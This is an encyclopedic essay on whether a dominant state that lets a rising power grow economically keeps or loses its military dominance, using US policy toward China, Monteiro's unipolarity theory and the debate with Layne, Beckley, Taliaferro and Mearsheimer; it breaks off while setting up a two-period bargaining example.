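# Accommodating rising powers by letting them grow economically

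## What it means to accommodate a rising power

A rising power is a state whose economy is growing fast relative to that of the strongest state. The strongest state can tolerate this growth, trading and investing as it would with any other country, or try to slow it. The United States faced this choice with China. In 1999 it signed an agreement to bring China into the World Trade Organization (WTO), which oversees the common rules of world trade. China joined in 2001 over the objections of American critics. In *Remarks by President Clinton on U.S.-China Trade Relations*, President Bill Clinton described them as arguing that China was a growing threat and "we shouldn't strengthen it".

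Scholars and officials disagree about what happens when the strongest state lets a rising power grow economically. Some argue that this preserves the strongest state's military dominance, because a state that can grow rich in peace has little reason to build a rival military. Others argue that it keeps the peace for now but eventually ends that dominance, because the rising state will turn its wealth into military strength. Many of the officials who supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization believed that trade would draw a rising state into the existing order and give it an interest in upholding the rules.

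### Two economic choices and three military ones

In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro defines a "unipole" as the only state able to fight sustained wars far from its own region. He argues that the United States has been one since the fall of the Soviet Union. According to his 2013 outline of the book, a unipole chooses both an economic strategy and a military strategy.

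On the economic side it can accommodate or contain. Economic accommodation means not obstructing another state's growth through trade, investment, technology or raw materials. Economic containment means deliberately restricting those flows in order to slow the growth. (In Cold War history "containment" also covers alliances and bases around the Soviet Union; here the word has only its economic sense.)

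Accommodation in this sense requires the dominant state only to avoid obstructing the rising power's economic growth, not to help it. American policy toward China arguably went further. John Mearsheimer, a realist scholar who sees world politics as a competition between states for power and security, complained in a 2021 essay that the United States had promoted investment in China and welcomed it into the trading system. The Foreign Service Journal (2022) quotes his claim that no other great power had a record of "actively fostering the rise of a peer competitor".

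The military side depends on the dominant state's attitude to the status quo, which Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, divides into territorial arrangements, political alignments and the global distribution of power. The dominant state can defend the status quo by trying to keep all three as they are, revise it by trying to shift at least one in its own favour, or disengage and let other states change them. Monteiro's outline of the book illustrates defence with the Gulf War of 1991, in which the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and revision with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. He gives no recent American example of disengagement from a main region because the United States had not tried it. A dominant state can also take different approaches in different parts of the world.

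Crossing the economic choices with the military ones gives six strategies.

| | Disengage | Defend the status quo | Revise the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodate growth | Leave trade open and bring the forces home | Leave trade open and uphold existing borders and alliances (defensive accommodation) | Leave trade open but push alliances or bases forward |
| Contain growth | Restrict trade and bring the forces home | Restrict trade and hold the existing line | Restrict trade and push forward as well |

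Monteiro recommends defensive accommodation, in the middle of the upper row, to the United States, arguing that only this strategy lets American military dominance last. A state can defend the status quo, including the distribution of power, while letting a rival's economy catch up only because Monteiro measures power here in military terms.

The military columns are also hard to apply. In Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (2015), three scholars reviewed Monteiro's book and he replied. Christopher Layne, one of the reviewers, doubted that the United States could practise defensive accommodation in East Asia or Europe, because it already dominated both regions and the major powers there wanted it out. Another reviewer, Michael Beckley, listed features of the status quo that China's leaders meant to remove, by force if necessary, including Taiwan's near-independence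 and the ring of American alliances along China's coast. "Defensive" therefore describes the dominant state's posture toward arrangements that already suit it, which the rising state may not see as defensive.

### Wealth, arms and rank

The views differ largely over how wealth relates to military strength. Latent power is the wealth, population and technology that a state could turn into military strength, while military power is the forces it actually has. In *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, Mearsheimer treats latent power as what states build armies from, and wealth as the best single measure of it. But he also says that latent and military power can differ widely, for several reasons.

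States spend different shares of their wealth on arms. In Mearsheimer's account, the United States was rich enough to be a great power by 1850 but became one only in 1898, when it began to build forces that could compete with Europe's. Until then it had needed only a tiny army to dominate its neighbours. Japan had a larger economy than the Soviet Union by 1987 but was still not a great power, because it depended on the United States for its security.

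States also differ in how well they turn spending into military power. In 1942 Germany occupied much of the Soviet Union's territory and controlled more than three times its economic resources, but Soviet factories produced 24,446 tanks that year, compared with Germany's 9,200. States also buy different things, and even expensive missiles that can sink ships near a country's own coast do little for it on another continent.

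Monteiro ranks states by what their forces can do. In his roundtable reply, he says a great power must have broadly strong capabilities and pass two military tests. It must have a fair chance of holding out against an all-out attack by the strongest state, and it must be able to sustain operations in at least one region beyond its own on a scale similar to the strongest state's. A major power passes only the first test, and a minor power passes neither.

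In practice, whether a state can pass the test of defence depends on whether it has nuclear weapons. Monteiro therefore counts as major powers all the nuclear states other than the United States: Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Japan is a minor power in this scheme, despite having one of the largest economies in the world. Jeffrey Taliaferro, the third reviewer in the roundtable, objected to a classification that puts North Korea in the same class as China, and Japan in the same class as the island of Nauru. Monteiro granted that the line was arbitrary and the groupings awkward. He kept it because he was asking which states could resist the dominant state and which could match it abroad, and the size of Japan's economy made little difference to either.

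Layne's objection is more fundamental. He would call any state that can defend itself a great power, and by that definition China was already one in 2015 and the world was no longer unipolar. Monteiro answered that definitions are only more or less useful. That is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because two people can agree on every fact about China's economy and navy and still disagree about whether American dominance has ended.

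### What a dominant state can lose

"The end of dominance" can mean at least three things. The dominant state may no longer have the world's largest economy, it may lose military control of one region, or it may lose its unmatched ability to fight anywhere in the world.

In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro accepts that defensive accommodation may allow other major powers to overtake the American economy, and in his 2013 outline he forecasts a world with one dominant military and several large economies. Total output, however, is an unreliable measure of power. Britain and Russia had similar total output for much of the century before 1914, as Mearsheimer points out, but much of Russia's was food that peasants grew and ate themselves. Britain had far more industry and far more to spare for war. A rising state could therefore pass the dominant state in total output some time before it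 had as much latent power.

Regional loss is more contentious. In the roundtable, Monteiro takes the extreme case of a complete American withdrawal from East Asia. He says this would be a momentous change and bad for Washington and its allies, but would not end unipolarity, because China would still be unable to interfere with American operations in the Middle East or Europe. Beckley thinks this separation is too neat. By his figures, Asia had 60 percent of the world's people and a quarter of its military spending, and a China in command of Asia would find it easier to send forces elsewhere. But Beckley's objection is about what tends to follow from losing a region, and Monteiro can accept that this might lead to losing worldwide reach while still treating the two losses as distinct.

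Regional control, global power and economic weight have not always gone together. According to Mearsheimer, the United States had made itself master of the Western Hemisphere by around 1900 and pushed the European powers back across the Atlantic. Britain could no longer hope to control that region, but it was still, as Monteiro notes, the most powerful state in the world, and its planners still wanted a navy equal to the next two combined. In the late 1940s the United States had more than half of the world's economy, on Layne's figures, but Soviet forces could advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the prospect of Soviet military action helped persuade Washington to press Britain, France and Israel to withdraw from Egypt.

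Anyone who claims that accommodation "cost America its dominance" needs to specify whether they mean economic or military dominance. China's economic rise alone is not evidence against Monteiro's theory, which predicts it. But it would be evidence against the theory if China built a military able to fight long wars on other continents while the United States kept to defensive accommodation.

### Appeasement, engagement, retrenchment and status

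Several related ideas are often called accommodation, and the one critics invoke most often is appeasement. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, define appeasement as a lasting policy of lopsided concessions meant to prevent a war, at least for a time. Treisman (2004) similarly describes it as unilateral concessions to an actual or potential challenger. The standard example, as in EBSCO's *Appeasement (diplomatic policy)*, is the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take the Czechoslovak border districts he had demanded.

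Economic accommodation involves no such demand and need not be one-sided. Clinton (2000), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, said the WTO agreement required China to open its market to American products and investment. The boundary does blur in one case, when a state's aim is to delay a war. Ripsman and Levy argue that British leaders in the 1930s mostly expected a war with Germany and made concessions to gain time to rearm. A dominant state that tolerated a rival's growth only to postpone a fight would have a similar motive, but worse prospects if the rival was the one gaining strength in the meantime.

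Engagement means trading with another state in order to change it. The usual example is Clinton's speech on China in March 2000. CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* calls it the clearest statement of his theory that economic integration would in time produce political liberalisation. The National Interest's *RIP* (2015) adds that American policy also assumed integration would keep Beijing from challenging the existing order by force. How far officials believed all this is disputed, and Johnston (2019), in *Failure of Engagement*, says that later critics have oversimplified a more sophisticated argument. Because engagement is defined by its purpose, the same tariff cut can serve both engagement and accommodation. But Monteiro's case for accommodation does not require China to become more liberal, so a failure of engagement would not by itself refute it.

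In *Resurrecting Retrenchment* (International Security), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent define retrenchment as a state retracting its own strategic commitments in response to a decline in relative power. They find it in eleven to fifteen of eighteen cases of sharp decline among great powers since 1870. A modest recent example is the American defence cuts of roughly $1 trillion over ten years, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Strategy of Retrenchment and Its Consequences* (2015) traces to the Budget Control Act of 2011 and the automatic cuts that followed. Retrenchment moves a state toward the "disengage" column of the grid, whereas under defensive accommodation the state stays where it is, at full military cost, while its rival grows.

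Much of the literature uses "accommodation" in a wider sense. In *The accommodation of rising powers in world politics*, T. V. Paul uses it to mean that established and rising powers adapt to and accept each other, with hostility between them gone or much reduced. This involves adjusting the rising power's status, sharing leadership with it through membership and privileges in institutions, and accepting its sphere of influence, which established powers seldom do. Paul calls accommodation full when the rising power gains a recognised leading role in both security and economic affairs, and partial when it gains only some of these things.

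Accommodating a state institutionally is very different from accommodating it economically, as the Soviet Union's case after 1945 shows. According to Paul, the United States accommodated it institutionally, and each superpower tolerated the other's sphere of influence, but each tried to contain the other economically. A dominant state can also do the reverse, buying a rising state's exports for decades while giving it no say in how the world is run. Status still matters to the argument, because a state that has grown rich may also want recognition, which open trade alone does not provide.

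### Balancing and the commitment problem

A rising state balances against the dominant state if it decides that the dominant state's military strength is intolerable. It either builds up its own forces, which McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, calls internal balancing, or allies with other states. Growing rich makes balancing easier but is not itself balancing.

Scholars disagree about how much a state must do to count as balancing. Monteiro reserves the term for efforts that could end the dominant state's overall military preponderance, so Chinese weapons meant to keep American ships away from China's coast do not qualify. Beckley, in the roundtable, counts a challenge to American influence in Asia as part of balancing American power globally. Much of the dispute over whether China has balanced against the United States comes from this difference in definition.

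A commitment problem arises when a state cannot credibly promise not to use its present or future power against another. No court can enforce such promises between states, and even a sincere government cannot bind its successors. Beckley gives the example of a small state hostile to the United States. The state cannot prove that it will never build a nuclear weapon, and the United States cannot prove that it will never attack, so each has reason to act on its fears.

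A dominant state and a rising one each have trouble making promises the other can rely on. Even if the rising state sincerely promises to be content with prosperity, in twenty years it will be stronger and free to want more, so the dominant state is tempted to hold it back while it still can. The dominant state can also break a promise to keep its markets open, which gives a country whose growth depends on those markets reason to prepare for losing access. Until Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations, ordinary American tariff rates on Chinese goods depended on a yearly decision. Permanent status made the promise harder to withdraw, though not impossible. Speaking at West Point as US Trade Representative, Charlene Barshefsky (2000) said in *Trade and American National Security* that if the United States turned China down, China would see no economic reason for the refusal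 and would be more likely to "read hostile intent into our every move".

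## The view that accommodation preserves military dominance

After the Cold War, scholars disagreed about how long American dominance would last, mostly because they disagreed about economics. "Declinists" expected other states to catch up soon, while "primacists" thought the American lead was too large to close. Monteiro noted in his book chapter *The Sources of Competition under Unipolarity* (2014) that Layne first predicted rivals would catch up by 2010, whereas the primacist William Wohlforth thought American power would go unchallenged until at least 2030.

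Monteiro thought both camps wrongly assumed that a state's military power eventually follows its wealth, and so argued mainly about whose wealth was growing. In his view, a government has to decide to turn wealth into military power, and it needs a reason to do so. The political analyst Oliver Stuenkel (2014), in *Book reviews English*, concluded from this that anyone trying to predict the future of American power should study why states arm rather than why they grow.

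In Monteiro's theory, a rising state's reason to arm depends largely on how the dominant state behaves. If the dominant state lets it grow and leaves the arrangements in its region alone, the rising state has little to gain from a global military contest. Monteiro therefore thinks that tolerating a rival's growth can both keep the peace now and preserve dominance later, as long as "dominance" means military dominance and "peace" means peace with other nuclear-armed states.

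### From survival to restraint

The argument begins with the assumption that states act rationally and care most about survival, but also want wealth. Monteiro says a state needs wealth to remain viable in the long run.

Without nuclear weapons, these motives would make dominance short-lived. To be sure nobody can conquer it, a state has to match the strongest state's forces, alone or with allies. Realists have long used this reasoning to explain why every bid to dominate Europe failed, from the Habsburgs to Hitler. Monteiro accepts it, and says that without nuclear weapons a unipolar world "would quickly disappear", in a passage Layne quotes in Wohlforth and colleagues' 2015 roundtable.

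A state has a secure nuclear arsenal if it could absorb a surprise attack and still strike back with nuclear weapons. Such a state can inflict enormous damage on any invader, however many ships and aircraft the invader has, so it can deter a much stronger state without matching that state's conventional (non-nuclear) forces. One country can therefore keep a huge conventional lead without threatening the survival of states with secure arsenals.

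A secure arsenal protects a state today, but Monteiro argues that long-run survival also requires economic growth, so a state that expects others to block its growth still fears for its survival. He concludes that a state with both a secure arsenal and room to grow has no security reason to build forces that could fight long wars on other continents. It can stop arming well short of military parity with the dominant state, even if its economy becomes the larger of the two.

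Monteiro's main example is China. In the roundtable he pointed out that China's economy was larger relative to America's than the Soviet Union's had ever been, yet China had remained a regional military power. His 2013 outline uses historical comparisons against the primacists, who say that China has not challenged the United States because the gap between them is too wide. If the Soviet Union could mount a global challenge with a relatively smaller economy, lack of means is a poor explanation for China's restraint. But the comparison does not show that American tolerance explains it, because a state that planned to wait until it was richer would also have looked restrained in 2015.

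### How other strategies bring balancing

Monteiro predicts that major powers will arm if the dominant state abandons defensive accommodation, though their reason depends on what that state does instead.

Economic containment threatens the rising state's future. Peace no longer secures what the rising state cares about most, so it builds up its forces to make containment riskier and more expensive for the dominant state. Pushing alliances or bases further into the rising state's region has a similar effect because, as Monteiro argues in the book's introduction, it might endanger that state's long-term economic prospects.

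Military withdrawal also leads to balancing. Once the dominant state's forces leave a region, the countries there have to defend themselves and begin to arm against one another. This shrinks the dominant state's military lead, even if none of them sees it as an enemy.

The reaction to a change in American strategy should be regional. Monteiro (2014) argues in *Competition in the Post–Cold War Era* that major powers in the affected region are likely to turn wealth into arms faster, pool their forces through alliances and eventually end unipolarity. The dominant state can act more freely in regions without a potential great power. Monteiro says that the United States adopted an offensive strategy in the Middle East after the attacks of 11 September 2001 without provoking balancing, because no state there had the economy to become a great power.

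### Competition costs and conflict costs

Monteiro compares strategies by two costs. A strategy's conflict cost is the cost of the wars it is likely to draw the dominant state into. Its competition cost is what the dominant state stands to lose if the strategy leads major powers to balance against it and end its dominance. The more a state gains from dominance, the higher the competition cost of putting it at risk.

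The gains he has in mind are largely economic. A dominant state can shape the conditions of world trade to help its own economy grow. Rivals with global reach might set up closed economic blocs and shut the dominant state out of some markets.

| Strategy | Competition cost | Conflict cost for the dominant state |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive accommodation | None | Recurrent wars with weak, defiant states |
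| Economic containment while holding the military line | Contained major powers arm | The same wars, with some added risk of war against the contained state |
| Pushing forward militarily | Major powers arm if the region has a rising one | More wars than under a defensive strategy |
| Disengagement | Regional powers arm against one another | Low, though others fight more |

In *The Sources of Conflict under Unipolarity*, Monteiro (2014) describes defensive accommodation as the only strategy that makes unipolarity durable. In his account, economic containment is worse because the dominant state bears the burden of competition and still fights small wars.

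That leaves defensive accommodation and disengagement as the two rational choices. A dominant state that disengages by bringing its forces home avoids wars now but gives up its military lead later. In Monteiro's theory, this trade-off comes from military withdrawal rather than from tolerating a rival's growth.

The choice between the two depends on the size of the costs. Monteiro argues in *The Scope of Unipolar Strategic Choice* (2014) that states maintain the international order only as far as it serves their interests, and that a dominant state may stop doing so if the costs exceed the benefits. He judged that the United States was far from that point. According to Stuenkel, Monteiro observed that American defence spending had not exceeded 5 percent of GDP in the previous two decades.

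Layne thought this figure understated the burden. In 1980, he wrote, the United States had 25 percent of the world's output and did about 22 percent of its military spending. By 2010 it had about 18 percent of the output and did slightly more than 40 percent of the spending. But a country's share of world military spending also rises when others cut their spending, as Russia did after the Soviet collapse. Although Layne's figures show that the United States bore a disproportionate share of military spending in 2010, they don't show that it could not afford to.

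American forces used more than 1,000 facilities in over 140 countries. Stuenkel asked how politicians in Washington would persuade voters worried about health care and schools to keep paying for them once China's economy was much larger than America's. Monteiro answers that disengagement will look attractive if the costs of engagement outgrow the benefits. This is consistent with his theory, because he claims only that dominance can last. But it means that American dominance could end without any rival arming against it, if the United States no longer wants to pay for it.

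### The wars that continue

Accommodation is supposed to prevent military rivalry between the dominant state and the major powers. It does much less for relations with weak states, and Monteiro expects the United States to keep fighting those that defy it.

During the Cold War, a weak state at odds with Washington could turn to Moscow for protection. In a unipolar world it has nobody to turn to, a position that Monteiro calls "extreme self-help". He argues that this worsens the commitment problem between the weak state and the dominant one, because the weak state gains more from acquiring nuclear weapons and the dominant state can attack without fear of drawing in another great power. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said after his country's defeat in 1991 that if Iraq had still had the Soviets as its patron, "none of this would have happened".

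By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War. The first two decades of unipolarity made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war.

Beckley doubted that unipolarity was the cause. The superpowers had clashed with weak states throughout the Cold War, he argued, when every local quarrel seemed to matter to their global contest, and a dominant state with no rival has less reason to care about such quarrels. He also pointed out that no country had started a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991, although under the theory weak states should have wanted such weapons more. Monteiro replied that most of the defiant states already had programmes by then. He argued that North Korea had got its bomb because it could do terrible damage to South Korea if attacked. The United States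 invaded Iraq, and Libya gave up its programme soon afterwards.

This answer is reasonable for the programmes, but it leaves little evidence for the theory of war. Monteiro accepted that nuclear fear, the mechanism he proposed, explained only one of the major American wars of the period, the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also said he was not claiming that unipolar worlds are more violent than others, since wars are too rare to compare them. The record does support the weaker claim that dominance has not kept the United States out of wars with weak states, and accommodating China would not change that.

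### Whether survival comes first

Beckley and Layne both attacked the theory's starting assumption that states seek only basic survival. Beckley said nobody had demonstrated this, and pointed to the older realist view that a state's ambitions grow with its resources. Layne argued that states value survival as a means to other things. Once a state feels safe, it seeks other goals, such as status, which can start an arms race between countries that do not threaten each other's existence.

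Layne's example was the battle fleet that Germany built before 1914. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg said that Germany needed a strong fleet to defend its trade, but also "for the general purpose of her greatness". Layne thought that neither Britain nor Germany threatened the other's survival, yet their rivalry did much to bring on the First World War.

Monteiro replied that it is ordinary to assume that states put survival above all other goals. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the balance of power, assumed this too, and so does Mearsheimer, who expects the United States and China to become rivals. The assumption therefore could not be what led to his own more hopeful conclusion, Monteiro argued. This is true, but it does not answer the objection, because his conclusion depends on the assumption, though it may also need other premises. Later in the same reply, he says that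 a state the United States accommodates will keep balancing only if it is irrational or does not put survival first.

Even a state that puts survival first can pursue other goals once its arsenal and growth have made it safe. Monteiro has shown that such a state lacks one reason to arm, but it might still arm for status.

Monteiro answers this in a footnote. Layne's examples of states risking their survival for lesser aims all came from before the nuclear age. Germany could build battleships for prestige because a war with Britain would not have wiped it out. Between nuclear powers, he argues, competition over secondary aims can escalate and threaten their survival, so a state that cares most about survival will avoid such competition. This is his best reply on motives, but it works only if leaders expect lesser quarrels to escalate.

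He also objected that a theory that assumes states are ambitious will naturally predict conflict, and so explains very little. That is a good reason to build a theory his way, but it doesn't help a government in Washington work out what China's leaders want.

Stuenkel made the point about status more concrete by asking what Chinese leaders would say to nationalists who complained that American destroyers routinely sailed a few miles off their coast. By his account, Monteiro recognises the danger but believes that even a nationalist leader would find it too expensive to compete with the United States worldwide. This is close to the primacist explanation that Monteiro rejects elsewhere. If expense restrains a nationalist China, the restraint weakens as China grows richer, and accommodation speeds up that growth.

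### Whether nuclear weapons make smaller wars safer

Beckley used Monteiro's faith in nuclear deterrence against him. If neither side would dare to start a nuclear war, he argued, each could use conventional force without much fear of the consequences. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox, because stability at the nuclear level may encourage fighting at lower levels. Beckley cited the China scholar Avery Goldstein, who wrote that China's leaders apparently held this view and were investing in forces that could win short, sharp wars.

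Layne cited two conflicts between nuclear-armed states, the fighting between the Soviet Union and China along the Ussuri River in 1969 and the Kargil war between India and Pakistan in 1999. In two other cases he cited, states without nuclear weapons fought states that had them. China sent troops against American forces in Korea in 1950, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973. Layne also noted that Moscow had competed hard with the United States from 1945 to 1949 and that Russia had opposed the expansion of NATO, the American-led alliance, after the Cold War.

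Monteiro dealt well with some of these cases. Only the United States had nuclear weapons for most of the years from 1945 to 1949, so that period is little evidence of what happens when both sides can retaliate. Russia's opposition to NATO expansion fits his theory, which implies that a major power will resist when the dominant state pushes forward in that power's region.

He was too quick to dismiss the Korean War of 1950 and the Arab-Israeli War of 1973 on the ground that one side had no nuclear weapons. His theory says that a nuclear arsenal can deter any state from threatening its owner's survival, so both wars are relevant. They suggest that an arsenal does not stop limited attacks, but they do not show that it fails to deter threats to survival, and his theory strictly requires only that it deter those.

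He offered no argument about Kargil and the Ussuri, and left readers to decide whether two clashes were significant. Yet his 2013 outline of the book lists Kargil among the wars that illustrate how conflict arises when the dominant state defends the status quo. Neither India nor Pakistan was trying to match the United States, so the war does not refute his claim about dominance. But it weakens his answer about status, because two nuclear powers fought over a secondary aim despite the risk of escalation.

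Monteiro did not reply to Layne's best case, which is that the superpowers kept competing intensely in conventional arms after the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity. He could have answered that the United States was restricting Soviet trade at the time, which by his theory gives a major power reason to arm. If so, the later Cold War can't settle the argument, because Monteiro and Layne would both have expected a Soviet build-up.

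Monteiro defended the theory mainly by defining balancing narrowly, which leaves out the forces China was building to use near its coast. The reply successfully defends his claim that unipolarity can last, but it is much less reassuring about Taiwan, where China would fight close to home and would not need global reach.

### Layne's charge of contradiction

Layne also accused Monteiro of inconsistency. If fear of nuclear war stops a major power from challenging a dominant state that treats it well, the same fear should stop it from challenging one that treats it badly. Layne argued that a nuclear war would leave both countries "equally dead" whatever trade policy had come before, so containment should be as safe as accommodation.

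Monteiro answered that a state also considers what will happen if it does nothing. An accommodated state that does nothing stays safe and grows richer, but a contained one declines, so it may find a risk worth taking that made no sense under accommodation. This resolves the alleged contradiction. Someone who would never climb down a cliff for fun might do it to escape a fire, even though a fall would be just as deadly.

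Layne's second argument, however, was that containment is less dangerous to the contained state than military confrontation. Economic pressure works slowly and needs a coalition of other rich countries, and such coalitions tend to weaken. In January 2015, months after Europe and the United States had imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, the French president was already calling for an end to them. A military confrontation could bring disaster at once, so Layne concluded that a contained state would do better to play for time.

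Monteiro called Layne's argument baffling, coming from a scholar who had spent his career arguing that rising powers always balance. But Layne was reasoning from Monteiro's premises, not his own, so this objection fails. Monteiro's substantive reply was that a state gains more by arming immediately than by waiting while its position weakens. He agreed that containment would be hard to carry out in an interdependent world and said this was a matter for evidence.

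The weak point in this view is the link between growth and survival. Monteiro counts North Korea as a major power because its arsenal protects it, even though its economy is, in Taliaferro's words, "in shambles". If such a poor country can make itself safe, it is hard to see why slower growth would endanger China.

Monteiro might say that a state has to keep spending to protect its arsenal against improving American weapons. He allows that new technology may one day make nuclear weapons obsolete. But this answer undermines another part of his theory, because a state that doubts its arsenal has reason to build other forces as well, even while the United States accommodates its growth.

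It is also unclear how much arming would help a contained state. Monteiro says arming would make the dominant state's policy riskier and more expensive. A bigger navy might protect oil shipments, but it could not make American companies sell technology or reopen American markets. Monteiro coherently argues that containment gives a rising state more reason to arm than accommodation does, but he has not shown that the extra reason is strong enough to produce a global military challenge.

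### What Taliaferro found missing

Monteiro calls the dominant state's strategy the most important influence on peace and on how long unipolarity lasts. Taliaferro complained that the theory does not adequately explain why that strategy changes. By his account of the book, the United States switched from an offensive to a defensive strategy in Europe after 2000, and from a defensive to an offensive one in the Middle East in 2001. He also asked why it attacked Iraq, whose power was declining, when Iran was growing stronger and had an active nuclear programme. He thought the answer depended on what happened inside the American government, which the theory leaves out.

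Monteiro said that his accounting of costs did explain the change. Drawing on work with Alexandre Debs, he argued that the attacks of 2001 made Washington less willing to live with uncertainty about Iraqi weapons, which raised the expected cost of a defensive strategy. The unexpectedly high costs of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan later pushed Washington back toward that strategy. He conceded that he had left out domestic politics and ideology to make the theory simpler and easier to disprove, and he invited others to add them. His account explains why Washington became readier to use force in the Middle East, but not why it targeted Iraq rather than Iran, which was Taliaferro's question.

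This gap matters more for accommodation than either man suggested. A rising state has to judge whether the dominant state will still tolerate its growth after several more elections. Layne similarly said that nuclear weapons do not remove uncertainty about the dominant state's intentions. Monteiro thought China would need at least two decades to match America's global reach, even if that were its first priority, so a government that waited for containment before trying to catch up would stay behind for a long time.

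Its nuclear arsenal would protect it from conquest in the meantime, so waiting would not be reckless. Still, a cautious government might want to arm in case a friendly policy does not last, and the theory doesn't really account for that motive.

### What would refute the theory

The clearest refutation of this view would be for China to try to match America's global military reach while the United States was still accommodating China's growth and upholding the status quo in East Asia.

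Monteiro allows that a state set on revising the status quo would balance even against an accommodating United States. If China's military build-up were the only evidence that it had such ambitions, no build-up could count against his view. A fair test therefore needs separate evidence of what China's leaders wanted, preferably from before they began to arm.

A defender of the theory could also explain away any Chinese military build-up by saying that the United States had not really been accommodating. Layne thought that American policy in 2015 combined support for China's growth with an effort to keep the upper hand in China's own region, so the defender could blame the military side of that policy. Europe is another case where the label is uncertain. According to Taliaferro, the book describes the United States as on the defensive there from 2000, yet the Baltic states joined NATO in 2004.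 Anyone testing the theory would have to decide what counts as accommodation before looking at how the rival responded.

China's failure so far to match the United States militarily is weak evidence for either side. In 2015 Monteiro said that even the gloomiest declinists did not expect China to catch up for at least another twenty years, so his theory and theirs predict much the same Chinese forces until the mid-2030s. China's effort is better evidence, especially its spending on the bases, transport and supply ships needed mainly for wars far from home. If that effort grew at the same pace before and after the United States turned from accommodation to containment, it would suggest Layne was right to think American strategy makes little difference.

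## The view that accommodation buys peace now and ends dominance later

Many realists doubt that good treatment can keep a rich state from wanting military power. In their view, a dominant state that tolerates a rival's growth avoids a confrontation now but faces a stronger opponent later. Monteiro denies that this trade-off exists. The best-known arguments for the trade-off come from Robert Gilpin, who wrote during the Cold War, and from Layne and Mearsheimer, who wrote after it ended. All three expect growth to lead to rivalry, but for different reasons.

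### From wealth to rivalry

Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, began with how skills spread. He drew on the historian Arnold Toynbee, who had noticed that the states at the centre of a civilisation tend to lose out to larger ones at its edge. The city-states of Renaissance Italy, for example, ended up surrounded by bigger European powers that had learned from them. In earlier centuries outsiders mostly copied military and political methods, but Gilpin thought industrial and economic methods had become increasingly important in the modern world.

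As rising states catch up, the dominant state grows more slowly while its consumption and defence costs rise. Borders, rules and prestige still reflect the old distribution of power. Gilpin used economic reasoning to explain why a rising state then tries to change them. In the chapter *Growth and Expansion* (1981), he assumed that a state keeps trying to change the international system until the costs of further change equal the benefits. Growth lowers those costs, so a state that has always disliked a border can now act to change it, even without a new grievance. Kind treatment discourages this only if it makes the existing arrangements more valuable to the rising state.

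Mearsheimer (2021), in *The Inevitable Rivalry*, argues from states' fear of one another instead. No authority stands above states to protect them, and no state can be sure what another intends, so he argues that the safest course for a great power is to dominate its own region and prevent other great powers from dominating theirs. This theory, often called offensive realism, dates from his 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*. Krepon, in *Mearsheimer on Great Power Politics*, quotes its central claim that great powers "seek to maximize their share of world power". Mearsheimer thinks China is copying what the United States did in the Americas, and would do so even if it were a democracy.

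Layne adds the desire for status, which he had also raised against Monteiro. In his chapter of Toje's *Will China's Rise Be Peaceful?* (2018), he argues that rising powers try to rewrite the international rules as the gap in power narrows. In Wohlforth and colleagues' roundtable, he had argued that wealth usually raises a state's ambitions and pays for arms, which it uses to secure its own region. By then it also has distant trade and political interests, and it builds forces to protect them.

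Mearsheimer expects China to build an ocean-going navy, because it depends on oil from the Persian Gulf. This step matters most in the argument with Monteiro, because Chinese control of nearby seas alone would not end American dominance as he defines it.

Layne also argues that China was restrained for decades because it first wanted to become rich enough to compete for control of East Asia, which is why it joined the American-led economic system. Deng Xiaoping, who led China's economic reforms, advised his country to lie low and bide its time. Monteiro attributes the same restraint to American tolerance.

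The historical support for these claims is suggestive but not decisive. Gilpin described his ideas as generalisations from history that he had not tested scientifically. Mearsheimer writes that populous, rich countries "invariably" turn wealth into military power, but that word is too strong given his own examples of the nineteenth-century United States and postwar Japan. He can explain both cases, and no stronger state protects China the way the United States protects Japan. Still, if China took as long as the United States did to turn its wealth into military power, that would make a great difference to policy.

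Layne (2006), in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, recalled that after the Soviet collapse he and Waltz had predicted that new great powers would quickly end unipolarity. None had done so by 2006. Layne answered that his opponents confused the absence of a new balance of power with the absence of any effort to create one. The distinction is fair, but it also lets defenders keep the theory for a very long time without a new balance appearing, because almost any independent move by another large state can count as an early effort.

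### What Mearsheimer would have done

When the Cold War ended, the United States no longer needed China's help against the Soviet Union. China's output per person was one seventy-fifth of America's, and its growth depended heavily on American markets, technology and capital. Mearsheimer thinks the United States should have slowed China's growth then.

Since 1980, the United States had given China its best available trade terms, renewing them each year. Mearsheimer would have ended them and negotiated a harsher agreement. He would have refused to make the terms permanent in 2000 and kept China out of the World Trade Organization in 2001. He would also have limited American investment there and strictly controlled exports of advanced technology, especially in aerospace and electronics, when Chinese firms were mainly copying foreign designs. Because China could have turned to other suppliers,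 Washington would have used sanctions and its security guarantees to get countries such as Japan to adopt similar limits. At home, the government would have spent heavily on research and discouraged manufacturers from moving abroad.

Mearsheimer accepts that harsher trade terms might have hurt the United States too. He would have imposed them anyway, because China's much smaller economy would have suffered far more. A government would make that choice only if it cared more about its lead over China than about its own citizens' income, and Mearsheimer thinks great powers have to reason this way.

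He says that under his policy China would still have become a great power, but much later, and would then have been too weak to seek control of its region. He also thinks the opportunity has passed. Now that China is wealthy, he argues, the United States can do little about it except deter war and agree on rules to prevent accidents.

### Bargaining with a state that is getting stronger

The commitment problem can give a dominant state a reason to fight even when its rival offers a peaceful deal. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell studied this problem with mathematical models of bargaining.

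Suppose that in each of two periods, two states divide a prize worth 100, such as influence over a region. In each period the dominant state proposes a division, and the rising state either accepts it or fights. A war can happen only once, and each side loses 20 by fighting it. The winner takes the whole prize from then on.

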